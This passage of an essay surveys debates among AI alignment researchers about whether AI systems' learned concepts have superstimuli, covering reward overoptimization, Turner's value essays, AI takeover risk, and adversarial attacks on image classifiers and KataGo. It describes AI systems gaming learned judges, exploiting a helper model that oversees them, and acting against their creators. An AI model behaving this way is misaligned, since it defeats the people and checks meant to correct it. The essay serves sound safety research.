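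Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, was unimpressed. He replied to wake him when the "allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He meant that the test is whether the image a model would itself score as most facelike looks human, not whether the generator's ordinary faces do.

The commenter cfoster0 asked why that should be the test, since nobody uses a face generator that way. Setting all of a generator's random input numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces a normal face. But Soares probably meant a different component. The generator behind Grace's examples was trained alongside a second network, the discriminator, which rates how likely a picture is to be a real photograph. Several people in the discussion predicted that a search for the picture it rates highest would find something horrifying, although one admitted not having tried it. The searches on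 AlexNet and CLIP suggest that they were right, at least for a discriminator without adversarial training.

The forecaster Ege Erdil replied to cfoster0 that people don't use the networks that way because they know it would fail. Erdil also thought faces are too forgiving a test. If a website shows one monstrous face in a million, nobody suffers and the developers can fix the fault, but being right on average isn't enough for an AI that makes decisions with very large consequences. Ronny Fernandez, who found Grace's argument more persuasive than Erdil did, saw another difference. People can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a human face, but a plan can look good to everyone who checks it and still be bad.

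Grace and her critics are partly answering different questions. Another defender pointed out that Grace never claimed the networks that judge faces can resist an attack. She claimed that learning doesn't drop important parts of a complicated subject, and generators are good evidence for that. Soares and Erdil ask what happens when something searches for whatever scores highest on the learned concept. As with pictures, an AI that samples its plans would expose fewer of its errors than one that searches for the best score. The main question is therefore whether an agent acts by doing that kind of search.

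### How hard an agent has to search

One argument for expecting agents to search is that people want better than typical results. Someone who wants a really good essay needs a way to recognise quality that still works on unusually good essays. Defenders of sampling replied that an AI could sample from good essays only, and could plan in the same way, by sampling plans that are both realistic and likely to succeed. This works best when the good examples resemble the training data. A critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce nightmarish faces, or none at all, if steered towards them. Good plans for a world transformed by AI might be just as unlike anything in the training data.

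OpenAI researchers have measured what happens when a system searches on a learned judge of quality. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its verdicts. They then had a language model write many answers to the same request and kept the one that a smaller judge scored highest. The true quality, according to the stand-in, followed a simple curve:

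$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of answers to choose from, d measures how far this selection moves the results away from the model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the judge. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the quality gained is 0.90 with ten answers, 1.25 with a thousand and 1.02 with a million. Some searching helps, but too much makes the results worse, even though the judge's score keeps rising. With larger judges and judges trained on more data, it took more searching before the results got worse.

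This supports Soares and Erdil's claim about the direction of the effect, but the decline is gradual. In this example, the best of a million answers is still better than a random one. One reason may be that every candidate came from a language model, so the search never reached the equivalent of static.

An AI could also limit its search deliberately. A quantilizer, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, draws at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the plans that a person might make. If q is 1%, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as a person to choose any given plan, so a disastrous plan that people almost never make stays rare. But the limit applies only to the quantilizer's own choices. It might choose to build an AI that searches without limit, since a person might do that too and the plan might score very well.

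Grace expects market forces to favour restraint. No computer can consider every plan, so no real system fully maximises, and buyers would have little reason to want a system that kept going until it caused damage. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. This seems right for damage that the buyer notices and pays for. But Grace concedes that some of the harm would fall on other people, so systems would be more agent-like than is good for society.

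### Turner's two children

In a series of essays in 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent with values doesn't have to search for high scores. Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about plans that she would *judge* to be hard work.

At first both boys study, but the second boy is trying to get a high score from his mental model of his mother. As he gets cleverer, he finds the model's flaws. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that involve the gym teacher score a little too high. Eventually he finds that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard while tilting his head at 63 degrees makes the model return a score of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first boy has no reason to look for such scribbles, because they would not help him work hard.

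Turner describes a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions. Someone who values sweets may reach for one on seeing it, think of a shop when hungry and salivate at the word. If one of these habits disappeared, the person would still value sweets. The habits also don't add up to a score that the person is trying to maximise. Forcing the neurons involved to fire as fast as possible would probably put the person in a strange mental state without getting them any sweets.

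Turner concludes that an agent like this would avoid its own superstimuli if it understood itself well enough. For an AI that values diamonds, the argument goes like this:

1. The AI chooses plans according to how many diamonds it expects them to produce.
2. Some lines of thought would trick it into overrating a plan. It might, for example, simulate a hostile superintelligence that is good at persuasion.
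3. The AI can predict that being tricked would leave it with fewer diamonds.
4. It therefore decides not to pursue those lines of thought.

Turner applies the same reasoning to changes in the AI's values. Soares doubted that training on diamonds would produce an intelligent agent that still cared about them. Turner answers, in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds would reject new values that led to fewer of them. This assumes that the AI already values diamonds strongly when it considers the change, which is part of what Soares doubted.

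One critic suggested that the first boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that such an agent can make terrible mistakes, but said that it isn't looking for them. Turner also conceded that one value can deceive another, in which case part of the agent is searching for an input that fools another part. For example, a person's desire for luxury might present a golden laptop as a way to stimulate the economy, so that their altruism goes along with the purchase.

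Another critic worried that an AI that searches without limit might outcompete one that doesn't. Turner thinks the opposite is more likely, because the unlimited searcher has to spend effort both on finding inputs that would fool it and on protecting itself from them. His argument is plausible, but nobody has built such machines.

The objection from Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, matters most for superstimuli. Suppose that a programmer wants diamonds, but the AI has a slightly different concept of a diamond and finds an odd object that fits only its own concept. The programmer sees an exploit where the AI sees a clever way to get a lot of diamonds. Turner's AI may therefore be in conflict with the people who made it, even though it is not in conflict with itself.

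Turner's third step therefore works only for errors that the AI can recognise as errors. It might well protect against static, because an AI that knew how its vision worked could notice that its lion detector was responding to random dots and conclude that there was no lion. It gives much less protection against peak shift. Hanson's pigeons weren't confused about which colour they were seeing when they preferred 540 nanometres to the colour that had brought them food. An AI with a similar preference for exaggerated humans could understand exactly how training had produced the preference and still have no reason, by its own standards, to correct it.

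### What cows want

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks some kinds of care are less prone to this problem. In an online argument with Soares, he pointed out that most people care at least slightly about what actual cows want, not just how cows look. If people liked only the look of cows, they might be happier with specially designed cow-shaped objects.

Suppose an AI can rescue only one of two passengers from sinking boats. One is a woman called Ana, and the other is a dummy that activates the AI's concept of a human more strongly than any person does. The AI knows the dummy is plastic and has no thoughts or feelings.

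If the AI simply values whatever most strongly activates its concept of a human, it will rescue the dummy. Knowing that it's a dummy doesn't help, because the AI isn't making a factual mistake. Yudkowsky similarly told a reader of his essay that a superintelligence would know a tiny smiley face is unusual, but the smile of someone with severe facial burns is unusual too, so knowing that a case is unusual doesn't settle whether it counts.

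If the AI cares about what people want, it will rescue Ana, because the dummy doesn't want anything. It will do this however strongly it responds to the dummy, just as someone who finds a doll adorable will still save the baby.

This AI's care depends on its concept of someone who wants something. If the dummy were instead a machine that had a few simple, intense wishes and described them movingly, it might activate that concept more strongly than Ana does. The superstimulus would then be the passenger's wishes rather than its appearance. Rescuing the machine would also be less clearly a mistake than rescuing the dummy, because if the machine really does want things, Christiano's kind of care should extend to it too.

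The AI could instead care about Ana in particular. No other object can then replace her by being a better example of a human, just as parents don't exchange their child for a cuter one. A superstimulus works by outdoing other members of a kind, so care for individuals who already exist blocks the most direct form of the problem. Christiano's phrase "actual cows" seems to refer to this kind of care. Some risk remains because the AI still needs a concept of what counts as the same person, and it might think a heavily edited Ana was still Ana.

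Christiano saw no good reason to be nearly certain that AIs would have no such care for humans. He noted that humans, the only intelligent species we can observe, seem willing to spend more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker creatures. AIs also learn to imitate humans, and their training rewards them for being kind, or at least for seeming kind. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

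Soares doubted that humans have this kind of care. Given the chance to satisfy the wishes of fish, Soares would rather help them develop until they understood friendship, which fish don't want. Christiano thought most people would act differently, and would try something else if the creatures hated their help.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, made the argument closest to the comparison with gull chicks. He expected that an AI with some kindness would direct it at a "superstimuli-human-ideal" that, by the AI's standards, deserved kindness more than real people do. For a language model, this ideal might be a thinking process much better suited to writing internet text than any person's, though Habryka called that example very speculative. Another participant replied that a kind AI would foresee a result it found horrifying and avoid it. Habryka answered that the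 result needn't horrify the AI, since people sometimes reason their way to moral views that they endorse and others find horrifying.

This is Byrnes's objection applied to kindness. It is a serious problem for an AI that values a type of being and is free to choose the best example, but less so for one that cares about the people who happen to exist. Habryka doubts that such care would last, because on reflection the AI may see little reason to favour minds that exist now over better ones that could exist. The disagreement is partly about ethics, so experiments on classifiers will not settle it.

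### Puppets and wishes

Soares had compared people's prospects with those of horses. Cars made most horses unnecessary, and many of the rest exist because some people like them. Similarly, an AI that cared about people would keep them only if it enjoyed having them around more than the "puppets" it could build from the same atoms.

The puppets are a superstimulus whose cost also matters. A gull chick can only choose between objects that somebody puts in front of it, such as the striped rod, but a powerful AI could design its own. The comparison applies only to an AI that values people for the response they produce, because an AI that cared about what Ana wants wouldn't compare her with a puppet.

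The page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025, makes a broader argument. They suppose that an AI picks up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", among millions of other preferences, and then list ways in which this could go badly:

- The AI grants any wish at all, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It satisfies people's spite along with their love.
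- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts all life forms as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that preferences interfere with each other. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make some changes too. They offer these outcomes as examples, not predictions. They also think it would be possible in principle, though not with today's methods, to build an AI that does what people mean without anyone having to list every human value.

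Only the nematode case resembles a superstimulus, because the AI's care goes to the wrong creatures. In the other cases, the AI correctly identifies humans but treats them badly. The argument about a narrow target therefore doesn't depend on fooling images and would apply even to an AI with a flawless concept of a human. But a list of bad outcomes doesn't show how likely they are. Nearly everyone affected would object to many of them, and an AI that cared about what people want could ask them first, as Christiano's answer about unwelcome help suggests.

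### Whether training will remove the flaws

If learned concepts had no serious flaws, it would matter much less how hard an AI searched. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this in 2018, in an exchange quoted in Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to always leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, like those that adversarial examples reveal. He predicted that when people began trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, no competitive method would be free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. He still favoured trying, and would have recommended giving Ian Goodfellow, who had helped explain adversarial examples, a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively.

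Christiano's best guess was that a network needs more capacity and more data to classify every slightly altered picture correctly than to classify most pictures correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

In 2024, Davis thought the evidence had moved somewhat towards Christiano's view. In one example, changes large enough to fool an adversarially trained digit classifier also looked meaningful to people, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it look like a 7 or a 4. In another, Gaziv and colleagues found that changes designed with robust networks also alter what people report seeing. Davis took this as a sign that the squiggles come from fragile features and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and that better methods could remove them.

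Davis also described a result that supports Yudkowsky's view. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million random test points. But its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it still assigned some points on each sphere to the other. A person might have noticed much sooner that every point was at one of two distances from the centre.

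A reader of Davis's essay raised a problem with extending adversarial training from pictures to values. The method needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and correct labels for the results. Both are easy to supply for pictures. When a superintelligence is searching for ways to change the world, there is no obvious limit on the changes. People would also have to judge how good each strange outcome was, and they are slow and may have superstimuli of their own.

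Later results support parts of both predictions. The large gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came mostly from larger networks and more data, as Christiano would have expected, although further gains look likely to require far more compute. Companies are now openly trying to build human-level AI, and current models such as DINOv3 still respond strongly to nearly blank images. Yudkowsky's prediction about competitive methods has therefore held up so far. Christiano's can't yet be called wrong, because it assumes enough capacity and data, and nobody knows how much is enough.

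New defences also keep failing. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes one from a paper at a leading computer security conference. The network classified 92% of unaltered pictures correctly. Carlini changed one character in the attack code so that it followed the gradient in the opposite direction, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%. He finds this worrying because researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about any other part of the field.

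KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human and chooses its moves by searching ahead, provides a test on a system that acts. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, even though the opponent itself was weak enough to lose to amateurs. A 2024 follow-up study tried three defences, including adversarial training, but newly trained opponents could still beat all of them. KataGo's skill and search did not remove the flaw. But KataGo reached the positions it misjudged because an opponent found them and steered the game there, not because it sought them out.

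So an agent might never look for its own superstimuli, as Turner hopes, and still encounter them if a rival or the developers' own training process searches for them. Some proposals for making AI safe use a second model, a "helper", to judge the main one. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* warns that the main system is more likely to exploit the helper's mistakes if the helper provides its training signal. If the helper's concept of human welfare had a superstimulus, training could teach the main system to produce it, even if the system never looked for one.
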